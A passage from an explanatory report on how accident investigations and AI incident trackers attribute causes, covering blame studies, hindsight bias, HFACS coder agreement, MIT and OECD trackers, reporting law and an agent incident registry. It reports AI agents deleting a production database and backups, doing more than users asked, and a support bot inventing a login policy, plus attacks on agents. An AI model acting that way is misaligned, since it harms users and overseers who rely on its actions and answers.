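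In the other version, the main driver heads for the pedestrian and the backup fails to step in, so both make a mistake. Participants blamed humans more than machines, by about 17 points in the first study and 13 in the second. How much they blamed the machine depended on who shared the driving.

| Study | The machine's role | Other driver | Blame given to the machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Main driver | Machine | 68 |
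| 1 | Main driver | Human | 57 |
| 1 | Backup | Human | 53 |
| 2 | Only driver | None | 76 |
| 2 | Main driver | Human | 60 |
| 2 | Backup | Human | 49 |

Some of this reduction is reasonable, since a backup driver who fails to act shares the fault. But a human backup lowered the machine's rating more than a machine backup did, although participants may have thought of two machines as a single culprit. Participants rated humans and machines as equally competent, so doubts about the machine's ability don't explain the difference. The difference disappeared in a third study, in which the drivers had to choose between hitting one pedestrian and five.

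In the second study, the driverless car and the supervised car made the same mistake, but participants blamed the driverless one 16 points more. If accident coders judge similarly, removing the human will raise the share of accidents attributed to design flaws even if the car drives no worse.

Participants in the experiment blamed the human more than the machine in either role. This gives little support to the idea, suggested by the disputed cases, that people blame a human mainly when the design gave that person the last chance to intervene. Participants seem to have blamed the human more because that person had also made a mistake, as the operator in Tempe did. Awad and colleagues worry that juries will therefore react too weakly to faulty machines, and they suggest that federal rules may be needed. Their participants were ordinary readers, though, and the descriptions made it obvious who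 had gone wrong. Investigators have to work that out themselves, knowing how the event ended.

### Judging a decision after the accident

A choice that led to an accident looks like an error if the danger seems to have been obvious beforehand. In Fischhoff's *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (2003), a reprint of a 1975 paper, students in Israel read a passage of about 150 words, such as one on the war of 1814 between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal. They then estimated the probability of four possible outcomes. One group read only the passage. Four other groups also read a sentence giving the war's outcome, which was different for each group, so three of the four outcomes given were false.

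All the groups had to base their estimates on the passage. Students who didn't know the ending gave a British victory a 34% chance, while those who had read that the British won gave it 57%. Reading that the Gurkhas had won raised the estimate for that outcome from 21% to 38%. Fischhoff ran six such tests on four events, and all 24 reported endings seemed more likely to the students who had read them. The average rise was 11 percentage points, with a range from 4 to 23.

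Learning the outcome roughly doubled the odds people gave it. At that rate, a danger that seemed 10% likely before an accident would seem 18% likely afterwards. The effect on the odds was larger for less likely outcomes, which is worrying because accidents are unlikely. But even the least likely outcome in the experiment seemed 6% likely beforehand, so the experiment provides little evidence about events as rare as airliner crashes.

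The ending also changed which facts seemed important. The passage said that British officers "learned caution only after sharp reverses". Students who read that the British won rated this the most relevant fact, at 5.8 out of 7, while those who read that the Gurkhas won gave it 4.1. Knowing the outcome may similarly affect what an investigator includes in a report. The refinery operator's decision to ignore the valve's indicator looks like a glaring mistake to anyone who knows about the explosion, but he also saw the misleading wrench.

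Asking people to disregard the outcome may not help much. In a second experiment, Fischhoff told students to answer as if they didn't know what had happened, but they still overestimated what they would have known.

Revising an estimate after learning the outcome can be reasonable, because a crash is some evidence that the situation was dangerous. Fischhoff accepted that a judge who had seen several identical wars could properly learn from the next one. He doubted that this explained his results, but nobody can calculate the correct probability of a single war.

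Attempts to repeat the experiments have had mixed results. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in a catalogue of replications, lists a successful replication in 2021, with 890 participants and a moderate effect of 0.6 standard deviations, and failures in 2024 and 2025. The students in the original experiments judged a war, a riot and two therapy patients, not the decisions of pilots or engineers. Hindsight probably makes investigators somewhat readier to record operator error, but these experiments can't show by how much.

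### What the manual tells investigators to look for

Investigators also work from manuals, which contain assumptions about how accidents happen. In *What-You-Look-For-Is-What-You-Find*, Lundberg, Rollenhagen and Hollnagel (2009) compared eight manuals and found that all of them used what they call complex linear models, a class that includes Reason's Swiss cheese model. The manuals generally covered people, technology, organisation and information as factors. The researchers concluded that the causes an investigation finds reflect the assumptions of its model, and that these causes typically become specific problems for someone to fix.

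If they are right, accidents in which every part worked will be hard to find in the records. An investigator looking for weak defences can nearly always find one, and may then stop before asking how the working parts affected each other. Several of the coding forms described earlier also omit these interactions.

However, Lundberg and colleagues studied manuals rather than investigations. A direct test would be to give investigators trained on different manuals the same evidence and compare the causes they find. People can disagree even when they use the same method, as Johnson and Holloway found in their recount of Canadian reports.

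### How HFACS sorts human causes

The drone studies showed how much the coding scheme can affect the recorded share of human factors. One of the most widely used schemes is HFACS, the Human Factors Analysis and Classification System, which Scott Shappell and Douglas Wiegmann developed for the US Navy and Marine Corps. It turns Reason's distinction between active failures and latent conditions into a list of categories on four levels.

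*A Human Error Analysis of Commercial Aviation Accidents* (Wiegmann and Shappell, 2001) applied the Human Factors Analysis and Classification System (HFACS) to 119 accidents on scheduled US airline and commuter flights from 1990 to 1996. The study included only accidents in which the crew played a part.

| Level | What it covers | Most common category, with share of accidents |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe acts | Errors and rule-breaking by the crew | Skill-based errors, such as missing a checklist item (about 60%) |
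| Preconditions for unsafe acts | The crew's mental and physical state, and how they worked together | Poor teamwork and communication (29%) |
| Unsafe supervision | Failures by supervisors, such as poor guidance or scheduling | Inadequate supervision (5%) |
| Organisational influences | Senior managers' decisions about money, equipment and procedures | Organisational process, such as time pressure or weak oversight (8%) |

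A design flaw can be hard to find in this scheme. If a confusing cockpit leads a pilot to press the wrong switch, the pilot's action is coded as an unsafe act, while the equipment's design is coded under organisational influences, as resource management. The coders used the resource management category for only three of the 119 accidents.

Only 16% of the accidents had any cause at the two upper levels. Wiegmann and Shappell suggest that either supervisors and organisations matter less in airline accidents than Reason's model implies, or investigators rarely identify their role. The second explanation seems more likely, because Holloway and Johnson found an organisational cause in most of the NTSB's major aviation reports from a slightly later period. Those reports came from the agency's most thorough investigations. However, Holloway and Johnson also counted failures by regulators, which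 would have raised their figure.

A psychologist and a pilot independently coded the 319 human causes in these accidents to test whether the scheme gave consistent results. Their kappa was 0.71, which Wiegmann and Shappell call good. But the coders could only sort causes that the NTSB had already listed, so the kappa measures agreement about where a cause belongs, not whether two people would find the same causes.

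### Finding causes is harder than sorting them

Independent tests have mostly found much less agreement. In 2010 Olsen and Shorrock asked 11 Australian air force controllers to code two incident reports with a military version of HFACS. On average, they agreed on the category 40% of the time. Four controllers also coded five reports twice, between 4 and 20 months apart, and matched their own earlier categories 36% to 46% of the time, about as often as the controllers agreed with each other.

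Olsen's *Coding ATC incident data using HFACS* (2011) found low agreement even when the researcher had marked the causes in advance, so having to pick out the causes before classifying them was at most part of the controllers' problem. Four controllers agreed on the category 36% of the time, and three human-factors specialists 35%. Even on the choice between the four broad levels, agreement was only 65% among the controllers and 56% among the specialists, so they often disagreed about whether a cause belonged to the operator or to someone further up the organisation.

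The US Department of Defense added about 150 detailed codes to HFACS. In *Evaluation of a human factors analysis and classification system*, O'Connor, Walliser and Philips (2010) had 22 officers use this version after an interview with someone involved in an aviation incident. The average kappa was a respectable 0.75, but most of the agreement was about which codes did not apply. Only 22.5% of the codes that officers selected were seen as causes by at least half of the group.

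O'Connor and colleagues appear to have used a version of kappa that assumes coders would agree on half the codes by chance, so their 0.75 is compatible with wide disagreement about what caused the incident. Suppose two coders each choose five codes from a list of 147 and have only one choice in common. They agree on 139 of the 147 codes (95%), counting the one they both chose and the 138 they both left out. This version of kappa gives them an excellent 0.89, but a version that allows for how rarely they choose any code gives 0.17.

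Coders also disagreed when they worked in teams. Military investigators work in groups, so O'Connor and Walker (2011), in *Evaluation of a Human Factors Analysis and Classification System*, divided 204 safety-officer students into 30 groups and gave each group the evidence from one of two accidents. Agreement between the groups reached 50% for only 14.6% of the codes they selected.

In a letter to an aerospace medicine journal, Burnham (2017), of the Air Force Safety Center, argued that five of the six studies that had tested agreement between HFACS coders found the scheme unreliable. He said the Air Force had therefore stopped using it for less serious ground accidents. Shappell replied that the problem was the detailed codes, not HFACS itself, and that the military should have reduced the number of codes. His reply addresses the studies of the Defense Department's version reasonably well,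 but it addresses Olsen's results for the four broad levels less well.

Shappell also blamed poor training and tests that required coders to find causes as well as classify them. Ergai, Cohen and colleagues (2016) avoided both problems in *Assessment of the Human Factors Analysis and Classification System (HFACS)*. The team, which included Shappell and Wiegmann, had 125 safety professionals who had just finished a two-day course classify 95 causes taken from real accidents. The team concluded that HFACS was reliable between people and when the same people repeated the task two weeks later.

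But each cause in this test was given as a single sentence, which the researchers had reworded if people in a trial run found it vague. One was that a captain had chosen to keep fishing despite a forecast of severe weather. Before a coder read that sentence, someone had already decided that the captain's choice was a cause, and had left out any pressure there may have been to bring home a catch. Coders can agree well at this stage because other people have already made most of the judgements.

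Researchers in other fields also find it easier to agree on what happened than on why. In *Do patient safety incident investigations align with systems thinking*, two researchers classified the type of incident in hospital investigations with a kappa of 0.95. A single researcher analysed each report for contributing factors and took unclear cases to a weekly meeting, so the 0.95 doesn't measure agreement on causes.

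Disagreement among coders affects trends in recorded causes most when the coders change. A coder who always blames pilots too readily will make the share of pilot error too high every year, but that share can still show a real decline. If a new coder with different habits takes over halfway through, the share can change even if the actual causes of accidents don't. Even a single coder, such as Baker's, may change habits over time, as the Australian controllers did.

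### Can language models do the coding?

Language models are attractive for this work because they can apply the same instructions to thousands of reports. MIT's AI Incident Tracker already uses one to classify reports from the AI Incident Database. In a pilot study described in MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026), two reviewers with backgrounds in AI research independently classified ten incidents, then discussed their disagreements and reached a consensus. MIT compared eight language models with this consensus and used the reviewers' original agreement with each other as the human baseline.

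The reviewers often disagreed, with a kappa of 0.31 for the severity of the harm and 0.56 for the level of risk under the EU's AI Act, even though MIT used a version of kappa that gives partial credit for near misses. Four of the eight models did worse than chance on the legal risk level, but all eight comfortably beat the human baseline on the causal labels. Those labels include the stage of the AI system's life at which the harm arose and whether anyone intended it, so they don't directly separate operator error from design flaws.

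This baseline is also easier to beat than it sounds, because the reviewers helped write the answers. Suppose they initially agree on six labels out of ten, then settle the other four by adopting two of each reviewer's choices. Each reviewer now matches the consensus on eight labels. A model as good as either reviewer would also match eight, and would appear to beat a human baseline of six.

Ten incidents are too few to separate good models from lucky ones. A model that would match the consensus 70% of the time in the long run has about a 15% chance of matching at least nine out of ten, and about the same chance of matching five or fewer. Each incident had three causal labels, making 30 in all, but one confusing report could affect all three. The sample also wasn't typical, because MIT chose the incidents to cover seven kinds of risk.

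MIT then used the models' mistakes on these ten incidents to improve the instructions for the legal risk level, and tested the new instructions on the same ten. With the new instructions, Claude Opus 4.6 matched or beat the human baseline on all five sets of labels. Some of that improvement may not carry over to other incidents, and MIT plans a larger study with a separate set of incidents for checking. The causal result doesn't have this problem, because the models beat the human baseline there with the original instructions.

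A larger sample would give a better estimate of agreement, but it wouldn't show that the labels were right. The reviewers and the models read the same reports, and MIT told the reviewers not to use outside knowledge. If a report leaves out a fault or repeats a company's mistaken explanation, even a careful reviewer may choose the same wrong cause as a model. Ten coders working from the manufacturer's first account of the Therac-25 overdose in Hamilton could have agreed perfectly, with a kappa of 1, that the cause was a switch failure, which nobody ever confirmed.

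A model can also give the same answer every time and still be wrong. When MIT ran models repeatedly on the same incident, Opus 4.6 gave the same classification 94% of the time, and Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, did so 69% of the time. The more consistent model is more useful for following trends. A better test of accuracy than consistency would use incidents that investigators later examined thoroughly. Coders and models would see only the early news reports, and researchers would compare their labels with the investigators' findings.

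## What AI incident trackers record about causes

A language model that classifies AI incidents depends on reports other people have collected, most of which are news. Pittaras and McGregor (2022) point out in *A taxonomic system for failure cause analysis of open source AI incidents* that aviation has long required incident reports that include an analysis of what went wrong. AI has no such requirement, and outsiders seldom know exactly why an AI incident happened. Researchers who want to count causes therefore rely on incident trackers, which are public catalogues of reported harms and near-harms.

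### How an event gets into a tracker

| Tracker | How an event gets in | Size | Fields closest to a cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Database | People submit news stories and other public reports, and editors accept or reject them | 1,505 incidents in June 2026 | None of its own, but outside groups add labels |
| AIAAIC (AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Incidents and Controversies) | Crowdsourced reports | 2,249 entries in June 2026 | Issues and impacts |
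| OECD monitor | Software collects news stories and classifies them | About 18,857 incidents and hazards in November 2026 | Type of harm, the system's task and its autonomy |
| MIT's tracker | A language model labels the AI Incident Database's reports | Same incidents as the AI Incident Database | Entity, intent and timing |

The AI Incident Database is growing quickly. By late September, the newest entry on its home page, *Welcome to the Artificial Intelligence Incident Database*, was number 1697. But the trackers overlap, so their totals can't be added together. *Who is Responsible When AI Fails?* (2025), a study from the University of Waterloo in Canada, compared the three collections and found that AIAAIC included most of the incidents in the other two.

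Trackers also count different things in their totals. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation that advises on economic policy, includes hazards, meaning harms that have not happened yet. On 6 November 2026, its *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* listed a study of how much water German data centres might use by 2030 and a report that a games company feared AI-made copies of its next release.

Even within a single tracker, some entries cover more events than others. Paeth, Atherton and colleagues (2024), in *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database*, explain that news stories often give too little detail to separate similar events. One entry may therefore cover a single deepfake (a realistic fake video, image or voice recording), while another covers a federal investigation into Tesla's Autopilot after more than a dozen fatal accidents. Percentages of incidents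 in this database count each entry once, however many events it covers.

Editors' own searches also affect which kinds of incidents are recorded. Atherton (2026), in *AI Incident Roundup*, sorted the 109 incidents added to the database from February to April 2026. The largest group was 22 scams that used faked or manipulated media, while seven incidents involved failures of AI agents and other workflow software. Atherton, one of the database's editors, had been searching news from the Balkans and southeastern Europe for cases it had missed. At least nine of the 22 scams came from Albania, Kosovo, Croatia and Bulgaria. Without those nine, scams would have made up 13% of the additions instead of 20%. Several of the nine happened in 2023 or 2024, so the search also changed the record for earlier years.

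The OECD's monitor avoids that unevenness by collecting stories automatically, but it has no field for causes. The machine-written summary in OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) attributes the deletion to an agent that misinterpreted a routine task. The labels cover the industry, the people affected and the type of harm, but not why the agent was able to delete the backups as well.

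Some of the monitor's records give the cause only in the summary. In one, a Japanese pizza chain's advertisements featured cartoon characters it had no right to use, because someone had mistakenly switched on a setting in TikTok's advertising tool. This was operator error if the chain's staff did it while running the campaign. A researcher who counted only the labels would find a violation of "accountability" and economic harm, but not the mistaken setting.

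### What "AI" and "human" mean in MIT's labels

MIT's tracker comes closest to counting causes. Its labels come from a catalogue of AI risks that researchers extracted from documents. The AI Incident Database's *MIT* page gives totals for 988 incidents.

| Field | Label | Incidents | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entity (the main cause) | AI | 699 | 71% |
| | Human | 281 | 28% |
| | Other | 8 | 1% |
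| Intent | Unintentional | 560 | 57% |
| | Intentional | 416 | 42% |
| | Other | 12 | 1% |
| Timing | After deployment | 958 | 97% |
| | Before deployment | 22 | 2% |
| | Other | 8 | 1% |

The label "AI" means that the harm arose from the system's own decisions or actions, and it can cover different causes. If a driverless car hits a cyclist because its developers trained it badly, the label is "AI" and the cause is a design flaw. If two trading programs each follow their rules correctly and together crash a market, the label is still "AI", but the cause is an emergent interaction. The definitions therefore don't support reading the first rows as 71% machine failure and 28% operator error.

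The "Human" category is even broader. The examples in its definition are "choosing poor training data, intentional malicious design, or improper use". Poor training data is a design flaw, malicious design is deliberate misuse, and improper use could be either misuse or operator error. The total of 281 incidents therefore combines those caused by operators, developers and criminals, and the published figures don't give a number for each. NACA's 1928 form avoided part of this problem by limiting "personnel" to the people operating the aircraft.

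Both labels can also fit the same case. Suppose a hiring program rejects qualified women because its developers trained it on biased records. A coder could choose "AI" because the program made the decisions, or "human" because people chose the data.

The incidents that the tracker labels as caused by "AI" are not all accidents. It labels 416 incidents as intentional but only 289 as caused by a human or by "other", so at least 127 must be labeled both intentional and caused by "AI". Some of these may be deepfakes for which the language model recorded the image generator as the main cause.

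In its timing field, the tracker labels only 2% of incidents as arising before deployment, even though design flaws exist before anyone uses the system and the field's definition gives coding errors as an example of a pre-deployment risk. The language model seems to label when the harm occurred rather than when someone introduced the fault, so using this field to count design flaws would suggest that there were almost none.

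### The rise in intentional and human-caused incidents

The MIT AI Risk Repository, which publishes the tracker, reports that the share of incidents labelled intentional rose every year from 2021 to 2025, as did the share attributed to humans rather than AI. Fraud, scams and targeted manipulation made up a growing proportion of incidents, while lack of capability or robustness made up a shrinking one. Systems that generate video, voices or images now account for around half of reported incidents.

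These trends run against the expectation that people will cause fewer accidents as machines take over their work. But they need not involve operators at all. Consider a database with these invented entries:

| Cause | Earlier year | Later year |
|---|---|---|
| AI system | 70 (70%) | 140 (47%) |
| Operator's mistake | 20 (20%) | 40 (13%) |
| Criminal | 10 (10%) | 120 (40%) |
| All entries | 100 | 300 |

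The share labelled "human" rises from 30% to 53%, although the operators' share falls by a third. If people used AI more than twice as much in the later year, operators also made fewer recorded mistakes per use. The whole rise in this example comes from criminals, and the growth of fraud and generated media suggests that much of the real rise does too.

The falling share of incidents attributed to lack of capability doesn't show that AI systems became more reliable, because a large increase in deepfake incidents would reduce that share even if failures became more common. None of the trackers records how much AI systems are used, so their data can't be used to calculate a failure rate.

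Journalists also find some causes more easily than others. Hoffmann (2025), in *The Mechanisms of AI Harm*, warns that the AI Incident Database over-represents events that attract attention or fit current debates. A faked video of a president is public, but an employee who gives an AI tool the wrong file may be the only person who knows why the output was wrong. *Who is Responsible When AI Fails?* found that victims and the general public were the largest source of disclosures, and that developers and the organisations using AI seldom reported incidents. Trackers therefore probably miss operator errors inside companies more often than most other causes.

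The tracker's charts let users select incidents labelled both "human" and "unintentional", which is more useful for studying accidents than the headline trend because it should exclude most crimes. The selection would still combine incidents caused by operators with those caused by developers, and it would depend on a classifier that MIT had tested on only ten incidents in its published pilot. MIT describes the patterns as indicative and recommends further analysis.

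### Optional schemes for harm and technical failure

The AI Incident Database also hosts two more detailed schemes, which human annotators have applied to a minority of its incidents. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a Georgetown University research centre, designed one to describe harm. By 2024 its annotators had coded 214 incidents.

According to the AI Incident Database's *CSETv1 Charts*, an incident counts as AI harm only if someone or something suffered harm that can be directly linked to the behaviour of an AI system. Of the 28 incidents that annotators placed in transport and storage, 21 met this definition. Two people code each incident independently, recording details such as the sector, whether the event was a test, and whether physical objects were involved.

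They also record one of three levels of autonomy: the system acts with no simultaneous human oversight, it acts while a person watches and can override it, or it makes suggestions that a person chooses whether to follow. A researcher would need that field to compare the causes of incidents at different levels of autonomy, but the charts include no field for causes. The coded incidents also weren't a random sample, as Hoffmann notes, so the mix of autonomy levels may not be typical of the database.

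The other scheme, Goals, Methods and Failures, does cover causes, and Pittaras and McGregor explain how annotators infer them:

1. The annotator reads the reports and records the system's goal, such as translation.
2. The annotator looks up earlier incidents in which a system had the same goal.
3. From these and from technical knowledge, the annotator infers the methods the system probably used, such as a particular kind of neural network.
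4. The annotator then infers the technical causes of the failure, such as "concept drift", in which conditions change after a model has been trained.

Annotators mark each label "known" or "potential" and link it to the passages that support it. This is more honest than confidently naming a single cause, and later annotators can change a label from "potential" to "known" when new facts emerge. In the first 41 incidents, 51% of the labels were marked "potential".

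The causes are probably less certain than that figure suggests, because it includes the goals, which are nearly always known. Incidents had an average of 1.20 goals, 2.43 methods and 3.78 failure causes. If every goal was known, about 61% of the method and failure cause labels were only potential.

Using earlier incidents as a guide is sensible when reports are vague, but it makes the scheme less suitable for detecting change, because new records will partly repeat the old mix of causes. Suppose annotators attribute the first ten chatbot failures to poor training data. They will then have some reason to attribute the eleventh to the same cause, even if it really resulted from a new kind of connection between the chatbot and other software.

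The scheme also covers only technical failures. Paeth and colleagues, who counted 188 incidents coded this way in 2024, say it doesn't suit deepfakes and other malicious uses, in which the technology may work perfectly. It has no label for a supervisor who stopped paying attention. Nearly everything it can record is a design flaw of some kind, so counting its labels would show design flaws in almost every incident.

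### Two studies that coded incidents by how they happened

Hoffmann's study, which CSET published in October 2025, comes closer to dividing causes among operators, designs and interactions. Hoffmann reviewed more than 200 incidents and identified six ways AI leads to harm. The last column of the table below matches them to the accident categories.

| Mechanism | What happens | Closest category |
|---|---|---|
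| Harm by design | Someone builds a system to do harm | Deliberate misuse |
| AI misuse | Someone does harm with a system built for other purposes | Deliberate misuse |
| Attack on an AI system | A cyberattack makes the system cause harm | Deliberate misuse |
| AI failure | The system makes errors, malfunctions or produces biased output | Usually a design flaw |
| Failure of human oversight | A person fails to catch or overrule the system's mistake | Operator error, often with a design flaw |
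| Integration harm | A working system does harm because of where people use it | Emergent interaction |

Hoffmann then applied the six mechanisms to a random sample of 200 incidents from the AI Incident Database, allowing more than one per incident. AI failures were the most common mechanism, found in 89 incidents (45%). In another 48, the public information didn't show whether someone had built a harmful system or misused an ordinary one. The distinction matters to a regulator deciding whether to act against developers or users, but less here, because both are deliberate misuse.

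Integration harm is the category in these schemes closest to emergent interaction. One example involves ShotSpotter, a system that listens for gunfire. After Chicago's police adopted it, dispatches to reported gunfire doubled to about 70 a day. Officers then took longer to reach people who had called 911 and were less likely to make an arrest. This could happen even if the detector worked correctly, so nobody could have found the problem by testing the detector alone. Hoffmann suspects that such harms are under-represented because they are less spectacular than misuse.

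Failures of human oversight are harder to classify. A testing company used voice-recognition software to detect people who had paid someone else to take an English test for them. The software flagged 97% of the recordings. Two employees had to agree before the company invalidated a result, yet they invalidated more than half of the flagged tests, and the British government cancelled visas on that basis. The reviewers made a mistake that should have been obvious, but the software was also badly flawed. Hoffmann notes that in many driver-assistance crashes, federal investigators found that the car had handed control back less than a second before impact. A driver's failure to react in that time can't reasonably be called operator error.

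*Who is Responsible When AI Fails?* found a very different mix of causes using a different source, AIAAIC. Two researchers coded 202 privacy and ethics incidents that AIAAIC had dated to 2023 or 2024, again allowing several causes for each.

| Type of cause | Incidents | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Organisational | 117 | 58% | Using people's data without informed consent |
| Human | 69 | 34% | Making deepfakes to harass someone |
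| Technical | 25 | 12% | A chatbot invents an accusation |
| No information | 15 | 7% | |
| AI developer | 10 | 5% | Building a tool that lets employers monitor workers |
| Governmental | 8 | 4% | A gap in the law on deepfakes |

The 58% partly reflects the choice of incidents. Complaints about privacy often concern what a company decided to do with people's data, so organisational causes were bound to be common. The sample therefore can't show how often organisations cause AI incidents in general.

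The "human" group again mixes very different things. It includes people who abuse AI tools and people who trust them too much. Trusting them too much is close to operator error, as when shop staff asked a woman to leave because a facial-recognition system had misidentified her as a thief, even after she had shown them three forms of photo identification. The group also includes public distrust of AI, such as the opposition of more than 56,000 parents to AI textbooks in South Korea, although this is a reaction to a technology and not the cause of an accident.

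The 5% for developers is just as easy to misread, because it measures the kind of cause rather than who was responsible. When the researchers asked who was responsible, AI developers and their partners were the largest group. The two results are consistent because the researchers classed a developer's failure to obtain consent as an organisational cause.

### One case under every scheme

In April 2025, users of Cursor, an AI coding assistant made by Anysphere, found that switching between devices logged them out. When some asked customer support why, an emailed reply from "Sam" said this was expected under a new login policy. According to eWeek, the email described the limit of one device per subscription as a "core security feature".

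The policy did not exist, and Sam was an AI system. *A customer support AI went rogue* (Goldman, 2025) reports that the story spread among programmers and that some said they were cancelling their subscriptions. Co-founder Michael Truell apologised for the bot's incorrect answer and said the company was investigating a bug that logged people out. eWeek linked the logouts to a security update and reported that Cursor now labels AI-written support replies.

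The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1039* shows only MIT's labels for this case. The labels in the other rows below come from applying each scheme's definitions to the press accounts, so a trained annotator might choose different ones.

| Scheme | Coding | What it loses |
|---|---|---|
| MIT | Main cause AI; unintentional; after deployment; false or misleading information | The login bug and the company's decision to use an unlabelled bot |
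| CSET harm fields | Information and communication; no simultaneous human oversight | All causes |
| Goals, Methods and Failures | Customer support; language model; invented answer, perhaps because the model lacked the real policy | The company's decision to use an unlabelled bot |
| Hoffmann | AI failure | The login bug and the decision to let the bot answer alone |
| *Who is Responsible When AI Fails?* | Technical cause (invented answer) and organisational cause (lack of transparency) | How the bug and the bot combined |
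| OECD monitor | Economic and reputational harm; content generation; high autonomy | All causes, except in the summary |
| AIAAIC | Issues and impacts | All causes, except in the description |

The most serious omission is the login problem. Without it, users would have had no reason to ask about logouts, and the bot would not have given its false answer. If the bot had answered truthfully, the login problem would probably have been a minor annoyance. The harm came from the two failures together, as in Perrow's accounts of small failures that interact unexpectedly.

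Still, it makes more sense to record two design flaws than an emergent interaction, because each part was faulty on its own. The software shouldn't have logged people out, and the bot shouldn't have invented a rule. Correcting either flaw would have prevented most of the trouble. Labelling the bot's replies helps less, because it gives readers a reason to doubt a false answer but doesn't stop the bot from writing one.

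The database's entry names the login system in a list of "implicated AI systems", next to the support bot. A researcher could find the missing cause by reading the entry, but MIT's downloadable labels omit it. None of the schemes would record operator error, since no employee seems to have checked the reply before it went out. If an employee had approved Sam's email without reading it properly, Hoffmann's scheme would have added a failure of human oversight, even though the bot would have behaved the same way.

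### What the law asks companies to report

Companies know more about their own systems than journalists do, so mandatory reports could provide better evidence about causes. The European Union's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring or medical devices, to report serious incidents to national authorities, normally within 15 days of learning of them. The provider must establish a causal link between the system and the harm, or a reasonable likelihood of one. It must then investigate, and it must inform the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes.

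The Act requires establishing whether the AI system caused the harm, and leaves the kind of cause to the investigation. This duty was due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the rules for high-risk systems.

Since August 2025, developers of the most capable general-purpose models have had a separate duty to report serious incidents and possible corrective measures to the Commission's AI Office. The Act specifies little about what these reports should contain, but a voluntary code of practice calls for a root-cause analysis. Developers who follow the code describe the outputs that led to the harm, the inputs that produced them, and any safeguards that failed or were bypassed. Those details would often be enough to distinguish a user's misuse from a fault in the model. But the code concerns models, and many of the problems described above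 arose in the organisations that used them.

California's frontier AI law, SB 53, has been in force since January 2026. Developers of the most advanced models must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's emergency services office within 15 days. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must also tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The 15-day report must include the date, a short description, the reasons the incident qualifies, and whether it involved the company's internal use of a model, but it doesn't have to give a root cause. From 2027 the office will publish anonymised summaries, which may contain too little detail to classify the causes.

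The OECD published a voluntary common reporting framework in February 2025. Its definition of an incident covers harm that results directly or indirectly from an AI system's development, use or malfunction. This includes harm from design flaws, operator errors and crimes, so an event can qualify before anyone has decided which of these caused it.

These duties would probably not cover the Cursor case, in which the main harm was confusion and some cancelled subscriptions. Trackers will still depend on the news for incidents of that size. Carnegie Mellon University's *Exploring the AI Incident Documentation Practice* (2026) proposes a mandatory US federal repository of first-hand reports that officials could investigate. It also suggests an anonymous channel so that engineers could describe failures without fear of retaliation.

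Even mandatory reports will have gaps. Paeth and colleagues point out that a company may not have logged what its system did, or may have lost the logs. Customers may also have adapted the system in ways the developer never saw. In such cases, a report can establish that an AI system was involved, but even the developer may not know the cause.

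## Failures of AI agents: registries, post-mortems, disclosures and group experiments

General AI incident trackers list agent failures alongside deepfakes and biased hiring software, and they rarely record how much an agent did before a person checked on it. Newer collections cover only agents, or only systems built from several AI components. None of them sorts causes into operator error, design flaw and emergent interaction, but some record details that help do so.

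### Does more autonomy mean more harm?

Kumar, HN and colleagues (2026), in *The Agent Incident Registry*, catalogued 487 events that involved AI agents and became public between 2022 and September 2026. They searched 17 kinds of source, including security advisories, company disclosures and court records, and merged reports of the same event. In 380 of the records, the agent itself acted. In most of the others, the AI system was the target, or a person acted on what it had written.

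Unlike most trackers, the registry separates attacks from accidents, and real harm from demonstrations that harm was possible.

| How the event came to light | Records | With real harm |
|---|---|---|
| Attack or attempted attack in real use | 110 | 92 |
| Failure with no attacker | 92 | 87 |
| Weakness in a product, reported responsibly | 199 | 2 |
| Research demonstration | 86 | 3 |

The first row covers deliberate misuse, while the 92 failures with no attacker are accidents, such as agents running destructive commands or publishing things nobody had asked them to publish. Tests of agents can miss such failures entirely. An attacker triggers every one of the 1,054 test cases in InjecAgent, which Kumar and colleagues compared with the registry.

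The comparison by autonomy uses the 336 records in which a generative AI system acted. Real harm occurred in 8% of the records for assistants, 8% for systems that ask for approval before important actions, 24% for semi-autonomous systems and 54% for fully autonomous ones. The groups also differ in how their events came to light, so these rates are weaker evidence that autonomy is dangerous than they appear. In the next table, calculated from the registry's counts, "field events" are attacks in real use and failures with no attacker.

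| Autonomy | Records | Field events | Share with real harm | Field events with real harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant | 83 | 7 (8%) | 8% | 6 of 7 |
| Asks for approval | 25 | 2 (8%) | 8% | 2 of 2 |
| Semi-autonomous | 169 | 52 (31%) | 24% | 40 of 52 |
| Fully autonomous | 59 | 33 (56%) | 54% | 30 of 33 |

The share of records with real harm closely follows the share that are field events. Nearly all the records for assistants describe weaknesses that researchers found or demonstrated, which rarely involve a victim. If researchers reported another hundred such weaknesses in office assistants, the share of assistant records with real harm would fall from 8% to about 4%, but nobody would be any safer.

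Kumar and colleagues also recalculated the harm shares in the full catalogue as if every group had the same mix of event types. The results were 42%, 41%, 34% and 45%, so the steep rise disappears. These figures are rough because the group that asks for approval has very few field events.

The adjusted figures don't show that autonomy is harmless, either. Fully autonomous agents may have more field events because nobody checks what they do, and the adjustment would remove that real effect along with the distortion. The amount of use is also missing, so the rates of harm can't be calculated. Fully autonomous agents had 30 harmful field events and assistants had six. If the autonomous agents had carried out five times as many tasks as the assistants, the two rates would be equal, but if they had carried out a tenth as many, their rate would be 50 times higher.

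One independent research site supplied 75 of the 336 records, and excluding those records would raise the overall share with real harm from 24% to 31%. One curator made or settled all the original labels, and the second reviewer could see them while checking, so there is no measure of how often two independent coders would agree.

The researchers declare that their employer sells security products for agents, which gives them a reason to make agent failures look common. But they also published the figures that undermine their most alarming result, and they say the registry can't be used to estimate failure rates.

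### The same failures in a different form

Wang and colleagues, at Carnegie Mellon University, asked what people could do when an agent failed. They drew 695 incidents from AIAAIC and the AI Incident Database. In 453, autonomy was low, meaning the user took part in each step. In the other 242, the agent took the lead, and the user only delegated the task, approved proposals or watched. The researchers sorted the incidents into 12 failure modes, allowing more than one per incident. The table gives seven of these modes, with percentages calculated from the counts.

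| Failure mode | Low autonomy | High autonomy |
|---|---|---|
| The agent does more than the user asked | 170 (38%) | 91 (38%) |
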